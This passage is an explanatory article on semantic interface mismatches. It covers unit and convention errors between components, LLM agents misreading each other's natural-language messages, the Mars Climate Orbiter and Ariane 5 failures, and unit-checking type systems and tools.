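# Semantic interface mismatch: from unit errors to natural-language messages between AI agents

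## What is a semantic interface mismatch?

A semantic interface mismatch is a failure in which one part of a system sends a well-formed message and another part interprets it under a different convention. For example, a temperature sensor in a greenhouse might send the message "30" to a heating controller. The sensor's makers meant degrees Celsius, but the controller's makers expected Fahrenheit. Because 30 °F is about −1 °C, the controller turns on the heating in a greenhouse that is already hot. This happens even though neither device is broken and the number arrived unchanged.

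The best-known real case is the Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft that disappeared at Mars in 1999 after a mix-up between two units of thruster impulse. The problem can arise wherever separately built components exchange data, and it has returned with AI agents. These programs are built around language models and often send one another instructions and results in ordinary English. An interface is the point where one component's output becomes another's input, together with the rules for that exchange. A convention is the rule a component uses to turn a fact into a message, or a message back into a fact.

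With those two terms the definition can be exact. Call the sender A and the receiver B, and let x be the fact that A has to pass on. A has a rule e_A for encoding facts as messages and a rule d_A for decoding them; B has its own pair, e_B and d_B. Each side is consistent with itself:

d_A(e_A(x)) = x and d_B(e_B(x)) = x

The mismatch appears when B decodes what A encoded:

d_B(e_A(x)) ≠ x, in a respect that B's action depends on

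The two equations show why such a fault can survive careful testing. A team that tests its component against its own data runs e_A followed by d_A, or e_B followed by d_B, and gets the right answer every time. The error appears only when A encodes and B decodes, which first happens when somebody connects the two components.

The clause about B's action also matters, because B can misread a value and still act correctly. In the greenhouse, the crossed combination turns a true temperature of x °C into (x − 32) × 5/9 °C. The result is wrong at every temperature except −40 °C, where the two scales agree and a test would pass. Suppose the controller should heat below 5 °C. When the greenhouse is at 0 °C, the controller computes about −18 °C and correctly heats. At 45 °C, it computes about 7 °C and correctly leaves the heating off. It heats wrongly only when the true temperature is between 5 and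 41 °C, so an engineer who watched the system through a frosty night would notice nothing wrong.

The message alone often doesn't determine whether the sender or the receiver has the meaning right. The theory of sender-receiver games, which *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) traces to work by David Lewis in 1969, explains why. In the simplest version, described in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025), the world is in one of two equally probable states, the sender chooses one of two messages, and the receiver chooses one of two acts. They succeed every time if both use message 0 for state 0 and message 1 for state 1, or if both use the reverse. Neither arrangement is better, but if the sender uses one and the receiver uses the other, they fail in every round. A signal therefore has two meanings, according to *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development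 Dynamics*, one from the sender's encoding (e_A) and one from the receiver's interpretation (d_B).

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) had large language models play a game of this kind. Alice sees a cat or a dog and can set a light on or off, without losing points, as a signal to Bob. Bob sees only the light. The pair gains 10 points if he guesses the animal correctly and loses 10 if he guesses wrong. Alice can also give up 5 points to remove the wall between them, which lets Bob see the animal and secures a net gain of 5. In one version of the experiment, each model wrote a program that played both parts. Across the study's games, such programs scored well with themselves but clearly worse when one program's half played with another's. This happened because the programs used different conventions. In the game with the light, many programs put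 cat before dog and on before off, so they used "on" for cat. Others treated off and on as the binary digits 0 and 1, so they used "off" for cat. Each program could decode its own signals, but the two kinds of program used opposite signals for each animal, which fits the definition of a semantic interface mismatch.

The models fit the definition less closely when they played move by move instead. Google's Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for cat and did well when paired with a copy of itself. In one recorded episode, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "on" to mean dog and described that as the natural convention. But when GPT-5.2 played Alice, it removed the wall about three times in four and otherwise tended to turn the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so its signals didn't follow the convention it had used as Bob. The definition assumes that each side has a stable convention,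 and a language model may not have one.

### Three questions about a message

Did the message arrive? Is it well formed? Does the receiver read it as the sender meant it?

The list resembles one by the mathematician Warren Weaver. In *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Weaver (1949) distinguished three problems: transmitting symbols accurately (the technical problem), conveying the desired meaning (the semantic problem), and ensuring that the received meaning leads to the desired conduct (the effectiveness problem). The definition above covers effectiveness in its clause about B's action. The list also includes well-formedness, which Weaver's does not, because computer programs commonly check a message's structure before acting on it. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, use almost the same three questions to sort AI agents' communication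 protocols, and find that most of them provide much more for delivery and form than for meaning. Usage varies. The European Commission's framework for digital public services defines semantic interoperability as "what is sent is what is understood", but it counts syntax under that heading as well.

Checks on arrival and form miss a difference in meaning. A check on arrival compares what left the sender with what reached the receiver, and in the greenhouse both are "30". A check on form compares the message with a description of permitted messages, and "30" is a valid number. A stricter check on form would not help, because a Fahrenheit sensor on a cold morning would also send "30", and the controller would read it correctly. Any check based only on the message must pass both messages or reject both, because the difference lies in the sender's encoding rule, which the message does not contain.

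The sender and the receiver can each partly guard against a mismatch. The sender can include some of the convention in the message by writing "30 °C", which helps if the receiver uses the label. The receiver can use outside knowledge about x. For example, a controller that expects Fahrenheit can reject "300" from a sensor that reports in kelvin, since no greenhouse reaches 300 °F. This check doesn't work for Celsius and Fahrenheit because their readings overlap too much in the range where greenhouses operate.

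JSON is a text format widely used to exchange data between programs. *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax*, the standard from the committee responsible for the JavaScript language (TC39), specifies the format's braces, brackets and commas but describes it as "agnostic about the semantics of numbers". The producer and consumer have to agree on what a number stands for. If they never do, a mismatch will usually be a silent failure, one that raises no error when it happens.

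Asking the receiver is also not enough to confirm that it understood the message. Weaver observed that if Mr. Y asks "Do you now understand me?" and Mr. X answers "Certainly, I do", Mr. X may simply have misunderstood the question.

### Two senses of "correct"

People often say of these failures that every component worked correctly, which can mean two things. A component may be correct by its own convention, meaning that it correctly decodes what it encodes and does what its makers intended. Or it may be correct by the written specification, the document that states what the interface requires, whether or not anything enforces it.

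The ground software that reported thruster data for the Mars Climate Orbiter was correct only in the weaker sense of following its own convention. It used pound-seconds, while the specification required newton-seconds and, according to the investigation board that NASA appointed, "was not followed". Meanwhile, engineers spent four months correcting format errors in the same files.

The opposite case is the maiden flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 in June 1996. Its inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement, ran software carried over almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One variable grew larger than it had on the older rocket, and the software failed while converting the value to a smaller number format. The specification required the system to signal such a failure on the data link and shut the processor down. Both the active unit and its backup shut down.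 The on-board computer then read a diagnostic bit pattern from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the supplier "was only following the specification given to it". The board attributed the loss to errors in both specification and design.

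Suppose a specification gives one encoding rule and one decoding rule, and the decoding rule recovers every fact that can come up. If A follows the encoding rule and B follows the decoding rule, no mismatch can occur. A mismatch therefore means that someone departed from the specification, that the specification has a gap or a mistake, or that there is no specification. These causes need different remedies. Enforcing the specification would have caught the orbiter's error but would not have helped with Ariane, and when two AI agents exchange a sentence of English, there is often no specification to enforce.

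### LLM agents and the messages they exchange

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on vast quantities of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. An LLM agent is a program in which such a model chooses actions, calls tools and writes messages. The software around the model carries out the actions the model selects, feeds the results back as new text, and keeps some memory of what has happened (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*). Many agents plan, act and observe in a loop until the task is done.

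In one common arrangement, an orchestrator agent splits a task into parts and hands them to specialised delegates. Reid and colleagues note that these delegates generally do not see the whole task. Each delegated job involves two interfaces, one for the instruction and one for the result. In an example from Anthropic's guide *Building multi-agent systems*, one agent reads a customer's full order history and returns a summary of 50 to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the main agent. The main agent must guess or do without anything the summary omits. Instructions can also omit needed details. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* reports that, without detailed instructions, one subagent looked into the 2021 semiconductor shortage while two others ran nearly identical searches on supply chains in 2025.

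Most of this traffic is free text, meaning ordinary language with no required fields, and the encode/decode definition needs some adjustment to cover it. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (Yang, Deen and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to a sender who writes a message about an intended task and a receiver who infers a task from the message and then acts on it. Since many wordings can describe one task, the test is whether the inferred task is equivalent to the intended one, even if the two are not identical. The paper treats the probability that they are not equivalent as dependent on the particular receiver.

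This separates misreading a task from doing it badly. If the message is "Who designed this building?", a receiver that names the wrong architect understood the task and failed at it, while one that replies with a profession did a different task. In the scheme of Yang and colleagues, a receiver may also infer the wrong task and still produce an answer that passes the check, so a good result is weak evidence that the message was understood. Their example of an ambiguous instruction is "prioritise urgent cases" in a hospital triage system, where one model might go by the severity of symptoms and another by how little time there is. In an invented case from Reid and colleagues, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger but still fragile. An agent that writes public announcements takes the word to mean "fixed" and tells residents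 to resume normal use, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout.

Engineers can limit such readings with schemas and typed messages. A schema is a machine-checkable description of the fields a message must have and the values each may take. A typed message is one that software checks against a schema before accepting it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a small schema for messages between agents, with fields for the sender, the receiver and the kind of message, which must be one of eight, including "inform", "request" and "propose". The content field is a string of natural language. Software can therefore check that a message is a request from one named agent to another, but "prioritise urgent cases" in the content field can still be read both ways.

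An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines the concepts of a domain and the relations between them. A hospital's ontology might have separate terms for how ill a patient is and how soon somebody must see the patient, so a sender would have to choose one.

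## What went wrong on the Mars Climate Orbiter?

NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter on 11 December 1998. It was meant to be the first weather satellite at another planet and to relay radio signals for the Mars Polar Lander, which was due to land in December 1999. Lockheed Martin Astronautics in Denver built the orbiter and ran it in flight, while navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California worked out its path. On 23 September 1999 the orbiter passed behind Mars with its main engine firing, and NASA never regained contact.

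NASA appointed a Mishap Investigation Board, which published its *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* in November 1999. The Board traced the loss to a data file used by the navigators, which gave the strength of thruster firings in the wrong unit. Some of the people involved had noticed months earlier that the figures looked odd, so the Board had to explain both the mistake and why it went uncorrected.

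### From the thrusters to the trajectory

The orbiter used reaction wheels, motor-driven flywheels inside the craft, to control which way it pointed. When a wheel speeds up in one direction, the craft turns in the other. Sunlight pressing on the solar array twisted the craft slightly, and the wheels had to spin faster and faster to counter this. Before they reached their limit, the craft fired small thrusters that held it steady while the wheels slowed down. Engineers call this procedure angular momentum desaturation, or AMD.

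Each firing had a side effect: it also pushed the whole craft a little off its path. The navigators needed to know the size of that push, and the information reached them in stages:

1. The thrusters fired, and the orbiter radioed data about the firing to Earth.
2. A ground program called SM_FORCES (for "small forces") processed the data, using the manufacturer's figures for how hard each thruster pushed.
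3. SM_FORCES wrote the resulting impulse to the AMD file. Impulse is force multiplied by the time for which the force acts.
4. The navigation software read the impulse from the file and worked out how the firing had changed the craft's motion.
5. The navigators combined this with radio tracking to estimate where the craft was and where it would pass Mars.

The mistake occurred at the third stage. The Software Interface Specification, which defined the layout of the AMD file, required its figures to be in newton-seconds, but SM_FORCES wrote them in pound-seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated each push by that factor. NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009), a case study for the agency's own staff, mistakenly describes the ground software as increasing the figures by the same factor. The figures were too small, because a push of about 4.45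 newton-seconds is only one pound-second.

The navigation software decoded every true impulse x as x/4.45, so each firing appeared in the file with the right direction and time but the wrong size. A push in the opposite direction, or one a thousand times too large, would have been much easier to spot.

### An illustration with round numbers

Suppose that one firing gives the orbiter an impulse of 10 pound-seconds (lbf·s), a figure chosen for illustration. Its change in velocity is the impulse divided by its mass, which was 629 kg at launch.

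What happened: 10 lbf·s = 44.5 N·s, and 44.5 ÷ 629 ≈ 0.071 m/s

What the software computed: 10 N·s, and 10 ÷ 629 ≈ 0.016 m/s

The craft's velocity changes by about 7.1 centimetres per second, but the software accounts for only 1.6, missing 78 per cent of the change. The craft became lighter as it burned fuel, which would raise both figures in the same proportion and leave their ratio at 4.45.

A speed of 5.5 centimetres per second is far below walking pace, but the orbiter travelled for more than nine months. If nothing else affected it, a craft with that much unrecorded sideways velocity would be 4.7 km from its calculated position after a day and about 140 km after thirty days. The real error didn't grow this steadily, because the Sun's gravity bends a spacecraft's path and the navigators kept revising their estimate from new tracking data. An article in The Space Review describes a persistent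 disturbance that people noticed, wondered about and periodically corrected for during the cruise.

The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. The navigators had worked on Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier orbiter with solar arrays on both sides, where the pressure of sunlight largely balanced out. The Mars Climate Orbiter had a single array on one side, so sunlight twisted the craft. Its designers had planned to turn it by 180 degrees every day so that the twist would cancel out over each cycle. Later studies concluded that this "barbecue" mode was unnecessary, and the project dropped it. Nobody told the navigators how the decision would affect the number of firings. If the firings push in the same general direction, the velocity left out of the calculation grows in proportion to their number.

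### The approach to Mars

The plan was for the main engine to slow the orbiter so that Mars could capture it. Everything depended on how low the craft would pass on its first swing around the planet. The estimates fell as it approached:

| Stage | Lowest altitude of the first pass |
|---|---|
| Target of the last planned course correction, computed on 8 September | 226 km |
| Estimates in the week after that correction, made on 15 September | 150–170 km |
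| Estimate about an hour before the engine burn | as low as 110 km |
| Lowest altitude that engineers thought survivable | 80 km |
| Reconstruction after the loss, with corrected thruster data | 57 km |

The estimated altitude dropped sharply in the final day before arrival because Mars's gravity by then affected the craft's motion strongly enough for tracking data to show how close to the planet it was heading. When the navigators finished processing those data, about an hour remained. Their estimate was still roughly 50 km too high, and above the minimum survivable altitude.

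The engine started at 09:00:46 UTC on 23 September. The signal vanished at 09:04:52, 49 seconds before the craft was due to pass behind Mars. The signal should have returned after about 21 minutes. Controllers tried to regain contact until 25 September. The Board concluded that the orbiter either broke up in the atmosphere or passed through it and went back into orbit around the Sun.

On 27 September the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about discrepancies in the modelling of velocity changes, and the unit error was discovered two days later. They could have had the same conversation in April, when the discrepancies were already visible, although the loss had since given everyone a reason to examine the thruster data closely.

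### Why nobody caught it in time

An engineer could have exposed the error before launch by running SM_FORCES on a firing of known size and following the result through to the navigation software. The Board found no sign that anyone had completed such an end-to-end test, and it could not establish whether an independent team had checked the ground software. The developers of SM_FORCES had a specification that gave the correct unit, but they didn't use it properly when writing or testing the program, and the Board thought they had too little training in why it mattered. The Board's second report (NASA, 2000) added that the project had never classified the parts of the ground software that affected navigation as mission-critical. A program with that status would have received a more thorough review.

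The AMD files also had several format errors and wrong specifications for the data on the craft's attitude, the direction in which it pointed. Because of these faults, the navigators couldn't use the files for the first four months after launch. Instead, the contractor e-mailed them when a firing was taking place, and they estimated its effect from the timing. Engineers had repaired the format by April 1999, but the files still contained values in pound-seconds.

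Somebody had to repair the earlier format errors because they made the files useless, but files with the wrong unit loaded normally and produced a trajectory. The software did not enforce the requirement for newton-seconds. Engineers elsewhere have tried to enforce such requirements with unit types and labelled data.

Within about a week of receiving usable files, the navigators could see that the figures understated the effect of the firings, but they had no clear measurement of how large the effect really was.

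The navigators relied mainly on the Doppler effect, the change in a radio signal's frequency when its source moves towards or away from the listener. It precisely measures speed along the line between Earth and the spacecraft, but does not directly measure sideways motion. Most of the push from an AMD firing was at right angles to that line. In the illustration above, the model omits 5.5 centimetres per second. The Doppler data would have shown all of the missing speed if the push had pointed straight at Earth, but less than 1 centimetre per second if it had pointed 80 degrees away from that direction, and such a small change is easier to attribute to some other small force. The main push was also at right angles to the craft's flight path, and it carried the orbiter closer to Mars than the navigators calculated.

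As the craft neared Mars, the navigators estimated its path from Doppler and distance measurements together, from Doppler alone and from distance alone. The Doppler-only estimates consistently put the craft closer to the planet than the other two did. In hindsight, this was a warning that the craft was closer than those other estimates indicated. At the time, the team had nothing to show which method was wrong, and it never resolved the disagreement.

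A better check was already available. Software on board the orbiter did its own version of the SM_FORCES calculation, in metric units and without the error, and the craft routinely transmitted the resulting velocity changes to Earth. The navigators didn't know about these transmissions until long after launch. According to NASA's Phase I report, comparing them with the tracking data early on might have revealed the problem. Comparing them with the ground figures should have been even more revealing, since the two sets would have differed by a steady factor of 4.45, the unit conversion factor.

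The navigators did not know about those data because of how the project was organised. They had taken over from the development navigation team shortly before launch, and had neither helped test the ground software nor attended the main design reviews. They assumed that the new orbiter was much like Mars Global Surveyor. The team was also running three missions at once, and only its leader and one dedicated navigator handled navigation for the Mars Climate Orbiter.

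JPL had a formal procedure for such problems, the Incident, Surprise, Anomaly report. Filing one would have started a process for following up the discrepancy. The navigators used e-mail and informal discussion instead, and the spacecraft team never understood their concerns. NASA's second report noted that nobody had filed an anomaly report about the AMD software and placed this lack of discipline "at the heart of the mission's navigation mishap".

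#### The fifth course correction

Even without knowing the cause, the team might have saved the orbiter by raising its path. The flight plan included four course corrections and the option of a fifth. Shortly before the orbiter began its automatic arrival sequence, team members discussed the fifth correction but didn't carry it out.

The mission team decided against the course-correction manoeuvre for several reasons. Nobody had completed the analysis, tests or procedures for it, and the arrival sequence left no time to send the commands, carry them out and verify the new path. A different orbit might have taken longer to adjust, and the orbiter had a deadline. It was to spend several weeks dipping into the upper atmosphere to slow down, and it had to finish before the Polar Lander arrived in December and needed it as a relay.

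The estimate of 110 km may have made waiting seem reasonable, since it was 30 km above the survivable limit. But that margin depended on an estimate that had started at 226 km and dropped twice in just over a week. The Board criticised the team's statistical analysis of how far the true path might lie from the calculated one. It also found that experts on Mars had not been fully involved in deciding whether to make the fifth correction, and that the project had set no criteria for that decision, which was therefore determined by the schedule.

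### Did two correct programs simply disagree?

People often describe the loss as the result of two teams each calculating correctly in its own units. The earliest official account, JPL's press release *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* (1999), is consistent with that version. Issued a week after the loss, it said that one team had used English units while the other used metric. Noel Hinners, a vice president at Lockheed Martin, said much the same in the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*: "We were transmitting English units and they were expecting metric units." The newspaper reported that it was still uncertain whether Lockheed Martin's contract specified a system of measurement. This mattered to the company because it faced financial penalties if a review found it formally at fault.

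The Board's report, six weeks later, showed that the two sides had agreed on a unit. The navigation software read the figures in the specified unit, and the software on board the spacecraft also used metric units. Only SM_FORCES did not use the unit specified for its output.

The popular version is right in a narrower sense. As far as the Board reported, SM_FORCES calculated the impulse correctly but expressed it in the wrong unit. When the navigators corrected the values and recalculated the path, they got an altitude of 57 km, which is consistent with the loss of the spacecraft.

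The reason the conversion was missing is less clear. Hinners said that data exchanges for the previous mission, Mars Global Surveyor, had been entirely metric. Thomas Gavin, a senior JPL manager, told the same newspaper, "When it was introduced and how it was introduced we don't know yet." The Phase I report identifies the missing conversion but doesn't explain how the omission happened. The Board's findings are consistent with either a programmer never having written the conversion or a programmer having lost it while adapting older code.

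### The error or the checks?

The Board named a single root cause, "the failure to use metric units" in the coding of the small forces software. It also listed eight contributing causes, including poor communication, thin staffing, inadequate training and the decision not to make the fifth correction.

In JPL's press release, Edward Weiler, who was in charge of space science at NASA, said that people sometimes make errors and that "the problem here was not the error." He attributed the loss to the failure of NASA's systems engineering and checks to detect the error. Carl Pilcher, another NASA official, told the Los Angeles Times that the loss was not a failure of Lockheed Martin.

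The difference comes partly from NASA's draft rules for investigations, which defined a root cause as the first action, or failure to act, that policy or individual care could have controlled in the chain of events leading to a mishap. Under that definition, a check that failed after someone wrote the faulty code can't be the root cause, even if it offered many chances to save the mission. Weiler spoke before the Board existed and was not applying its definition.

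But on a strict reading of the definition, the root cause could be the development team's lack of training rather than the faulty code the Board identified. Failing to train the team was also a failure to act, it was under the project's control, and it came before the faulty code. According to NASA's second report, the team's inexperience was a key factor in the root cause, and proper training might have uncovered the problem. Stopping at the code still makes practical sense, because investigators could verify the unit error by correcting it and recalculating the trajectory, whereas nobody could rerun the project with a better-trained team.

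A separate panel took a view closer to Weiler's in NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Report* (2000). It accepted that the contractor had supplied data in the wrong unit, but argued that errors are inevitable in complex space systems, so a project has to be able to find and correct them. On this mission, it said, the checks had allowed "a single error to result in a mission failure".

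The panel also explained why the checks were so weak. NASA had developed the orbiter and the Polar Lander together for $188 million in 1999 dollars. Mars Pathfinder, a successful mission with one lander and a small rover, had cost $196 million. The joint project spent $5 million on project management, compared with Pathfinder's $11 million, and $6 million on mission engineering and preparing for operations, compared with $10 million. The panel judged the project underfunded by at least 30 per cent. Because the budget, launch date, scientific goals and launch vehicle were all largely fixed, the project could adjust only the level of risk.

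These accounts agree on the facts. If SM_FORCES had written its output in newton-seconds, there would have been no unit error. If the project had run an end-to-end test, compared the ground figures with those from the spacecraft or pursued the anomaly in April, it would probably have found the error with months to spare. The failed checks explain more of the loss than the root cause does, because the project had so many separate opportunities to recover.

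The Polar Lander is a rough test of how much correcting the units could achieve. According to NASA's 2009 case study, the navigators fixed the software for the lander, which reached Mars on the correct trajectory. NASA lost it anyway on 3 December 1999. The lander sent no data during its descent, so investigators had to infer the cause from tests. The NASA panel thought the most likely explanation was that the landing legs triggered a false signal in the touchdown sensors as they unfolded. The software would have treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers had run a full system test before launch with the touchdown sensors wired incorrectly, and nobody repeated the test after correcting the wiring.

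## Can unit-aware types and checkers stop numeric mismatches?

Most programming languages represent 10 newton-seconds and 10 pound-seconds as the same number. A language's type system sets which operations a program may perform on which data. It usually stops a programmer from multiplying a number by text, but it has a single type for all ordinary decimal numbers. If the type also recorded the unit, the compiler (which translates source code into a form a computer can run) could find a missing conversion before anyone ran the software.

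### How a compiler tracks units

Kennedy (1997), in *Relational Parametricity and Units of Measure*, describes a small language in which every number has a unit as part of its type. A unit can be a symbol such as kg or s, the symbol 1 for a pure number, a product of two units, or the inverse of a unit. Units obey four rules:

u · v = v · u

(u · v) · w = u · (v · w)

u · 1 = u

u · u⁻¹ = 1

Mathematicians call a structure with these properties an Abelian group. The rules let a compiler rearrange and cancel units to reduce any unit to a standard form, such as kg · m · s⁻². Two units are equal if their standard forms match.

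Multiplying a number with unit u by a number with unit v gives a number with unit u · v. Addition, subtraction and comparison require both numbers to have the same unit. Constants such as 2 have no unit, but zero can take any unit, because the sum of an empty list of lengths is zero and still has to be a length.

F#, a programming language from Microsoft, has a system of this kind built in. In a talk on the subject, *Types for Units-of-Measure in F#*, Kennedy used the Mars Climate Orbiter as one of the motivating cases. A programmer who has declared N (newton), lbf (pound of force) and s (second) as units can write:

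`let impulse (force: float<N>) (time: float<s>) = force * time`

The line gives no unit for the result, and the compiler infers N · s. The program might then add this impulse to a running total.

- If the total is in N · s, addition requires N · s = N · s, and the compiler accepts the line.
- If the total is in lbf · s, addition requires N · s = lbf · s. Cancelling s leaves N = lbf. The programmer declared these as separate units and no rule makes them equal, so the compiler rejects the line.

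The programmer can fix the second case by multiplying the total by 4.45 N/lbf, which turns lbf · s into N · s. The compiler checks the unit of that factor but not its value, so it would also accept 0.225 N/lbf, even though 0.225 is the number for converting newtons to pounds-force.

The same algebra can fill in units that the programmer left out. If the force has an unknown unit u, adding force times time to a total in N · s requires u · s = N · s, so u must be N. *Decidable By Construction* (2026) gives another example of checking, in which the compiler accepts F − ma (force minus mass times acceleration) but rejects it if a velocity replaces the acceleration.

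Kennedy's types track units, which matters for the orbiter because many checks compare only dimensions, meaning kinds of quantity such as length or mass. Newton-seconds and pound-seconds have the same dimension (mass times length divided by time), so a check on dimensions alone would let the program add them. *CORSIKA 8* (2026), a C++ framework for simulating cascades of particles, combines dimension types with automatic conversion. Each type records seven exponents, for dimensions such as length, mass and time, and the software converts values to common base units. The conversion is correct if whoever enters a value names the right unit.

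### Changing the units everywhere at once

Kennedy had shown in an earlier dissertation that a program that passes such a compiler's checks cannot have a dimension error while it runs. The main theorem of the 1997 paper is that the behaviour of a well-typed program does not depend on the units chosen for its base quantities.

A function that squares any quantity takes an input in unit u and returns an output in u². Converting a mass from kilograms to pounds multiplies the number by about 2.2. By the theorem, the function's output is then multiplied by 2.2², or about 4.8, which is the factor for converting square kilograms to square pounds. Converting before or after the calculation therefore gives the same answer.

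If SM_FORCES and the navigation software had been parts of one well-typed program, engineers could have switched the whole program from newtons to pounds of force and computed the same trajectory. Changing the encoding and decoding rules together is harmless, and a type system that covers both can prevent either from changing alone.

The theorem also implies that programmers can't use ordinary arithmetic alone to write a general square root function, which turns a number in u² into a number in u, unless the function always returns zero. The usual method starts from a guess and improves it, but for an area in square metres the guess would have to be in metres, and no combination of square metres and pure numbers gives a value in metres. A language therefore has to provide square root as a built-in function.

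Kennedy's result concerns changes of scale, such as metres to feet, but Celsius and Fahrenheit also have different zero points. A compiler can still treat the two as separate symbols, which would catch the greenhouse error from the first section if both devices ran the same typed program. However, the devices do not share a typed program, and neither did the two organisations that flew the orbiter.

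### What checkers find in real code

Most existing software has no unit types. A static checker, which analyses source code without running it, can still look for unit errors, but it needs another source of information about what the numbers mean.

Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum (2017), in *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations*, took unit information from the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used set of software that lets the parts of a robot exchange standard messages. The documentation for these messages gives units for many fields, such as metres per second for forward speed. The researchers spent three or four days recording the units of 246 fields and function results. Their checker follows those units through the assignments and arithmetic of any program that uses the messages.

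Many variables still have no known unit. If a program adds such a variable to a length, the checker treats the variable as a length too, but if the program multiplies them, the checker treats the unit of the result as unknown. A warning is high-confidence only if all the units involved are known.

The researchers ran it on 213 robot systems with 934,124 lines of code, which took 108 minutes on a laptop. It reported inconsistencies in 11 per cent of the systems. They then judged each warning by hand:

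| Confidence | Real inconsistencies | False alarms | False alarms as a share of warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 6 | 13% |
| Low | 64 | 107 | 63% |

The table says nothing about how many errors the checker missed, because nobody had a full list of the errors in the code.

Kate, Ore and colleagues (2018), in *phys*, give an example of what these tools catch. A robot's program computes a distance from two errors in position:

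`err_d = sqrt(err_x * err_x + err_y + err_y)`

The second plus sign should be a multiplication sign. As written, the line adds metres to square metres, but an ordinary compiler accepts it. With errors of 3 and 4 metres, it gives about 4.1 metres instead of the correct 5. A test with err_y equal to 2 would still pass, because 2 + 2 = 2 × 2. Ore and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in code for the robot Romeo, and its developers fixed it as soon as they heard about it.

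Not everyone considers such findings errors. Ore and colleagues showed eight of them to ten robotics researchers from six laboratories. The researchers called the inconsistency problematic in 56 per cent of their answers, "maybe" problematic in 34 per cent, and not problematic in 10 per cent. One person gave half of the "not problematic" answers, and expected the tool to get stuck on "hacks that actually are workable solutions".

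Kate and colleagues built a successor, phys, which also uses variable names. A variable called `vel_x` is probably a velocity, and phys treats that link as a probability. In *Is it a Bug?*, Canelas, Tabor and colleagues ran phys on 970 files with its low-confidence warnings switched on and examined the 180 mismatches it reported. Some were false alarms, only a minority were plain programming errors such as typos, and many of the rest were deliberate.

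A robot with two driven wheels steers by turning them at different speeds. Programmers often compute one wheel's speed as the robot's forward speed minus its rate of turn, which subtracts radians per second from metres per second. Canelas and colleagues regard this as standard practice that a checker should ignore. However, the full formula multiplies the rate of turn by half the distance between the wheels. The unit mismatch is intentional, but it marks an unstated assumption that this factor is 1 or that a later step corrects the scale. The code may fail when someone reuses it on a wider robot.

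They also describe how some programmers put a robot's heading, an angle, in the height field of a standard position message, because a robot that moves on a flat floor doesn't need that field. This works as long as every receiver reads the field as a heading, but a new component written from the official documentation would read the angle as a height in metres. Phys analyses one file at a time, so it can report that the sender departs from the documentation but can't check whether the receiver departs from it in the same way.

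### Why developers seldom use unit types

Of the 213 systems that Ore and colleagues examined, only three used boost::units, a library that adds units to C++, although it was available to all of them. None used a language with built-in units, but that figure means little because the researchers had selected projects written in C++.

One obstacle is the work of adding units to existing code. To use boost::units in an existing program, developers have to convert every variable that appears in an expression with physical units. CamFort, a checker for the scientific programming language Fortran, requires less work because scientists annotate only some of the variables and the tool infers the units of the rest. Danish, Allamanis and colleagues write in *Learning units-of-measure from scientific code* that many users find even that onerous.

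Strict unit checking can also reject normal notation. Particle physicists often choose units in which the speed of light is 1 and write E² = p² + m² for energy, momentum and mass. In SI units the three quantities have different dimensions, so a strict compiler rejects a formula that is standard in the field. CORSIKA 8 has to handle these natural units separately and convert values in the few places where they meet SI units. False alarms also deter developers, and Canelas and colleagues argue that irrelevant warnings make them trust a checker less. Most of this evidence comes from people who build such tools, so it is stronger evidence that adoption is low than of which reasons matter most.

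### What a unit leaves out

The most serious limitation for interfaces is that units exist only at compile time. In Kennedy's formal account, a number with a unit has the same meaning at run time as a number without one. When a program writes 10 newton-seconds to a plain data file, the file contains only "10". The program that reads the file can declare the value to be in newton-seconds, but its compiler cannot check that declaration.

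Unit types in the sender's code could still have saved the orbiter. If the function in SM_FORCES that wrote the AMD file had accepted only newton-seconds, the compiler would have rejected a value in pound-seconds, and somebody would have had to add the conversion. A programmer would still have needed to copy the unit correctly from the specification into the function, and to label the manufacturer's thruster figures correctly where the program read them in. The developers had the specification and didn't use it properly, so they might have got the labels wrong too. But they would have had to write a unit down, and a reviewer could have compared it with the specification.

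Different quantities can have the same unit. Torque, the twisting effect of a force, is force times distance, and so is energy. Both have the unit kg · m² · s⁻², so a unit checker will let a program add them. Angles cause a related problem because an angle is a ratio of two lengths, which has no dimension. Ore and colleagues' checker ignores radians in multiplication but doesn't let a program add them to a different unit.

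Unit checks also miss mismatches in conventions that aren't units, such as reference frames and time standards. The 12th Global Trajectory Optimization Competition (GTOC 12), a 2023 contest to plan an asteroid-mining campaign, specified both. According to the rules reproduced in *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues, 2026), positions must be in kilometres in a frame aligned with the plane of Earth's orbit, and times must be in Terrestrial Time, a standard used in astronomy. Positions in a frame aligned with Earth's equator are also in kilometres, but the two frames differ by a tilt of about 23.4 degrees, so confusing them can misplace Earth by some 60 million km. Terrestrial Time runs about 69 seconds ahead of UTC, the basis of civil time. Earth moves about 30 km per second, so confusing the two standards misplaces it by about 2,000 km, twice the 1,000 km error the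 competition allows.

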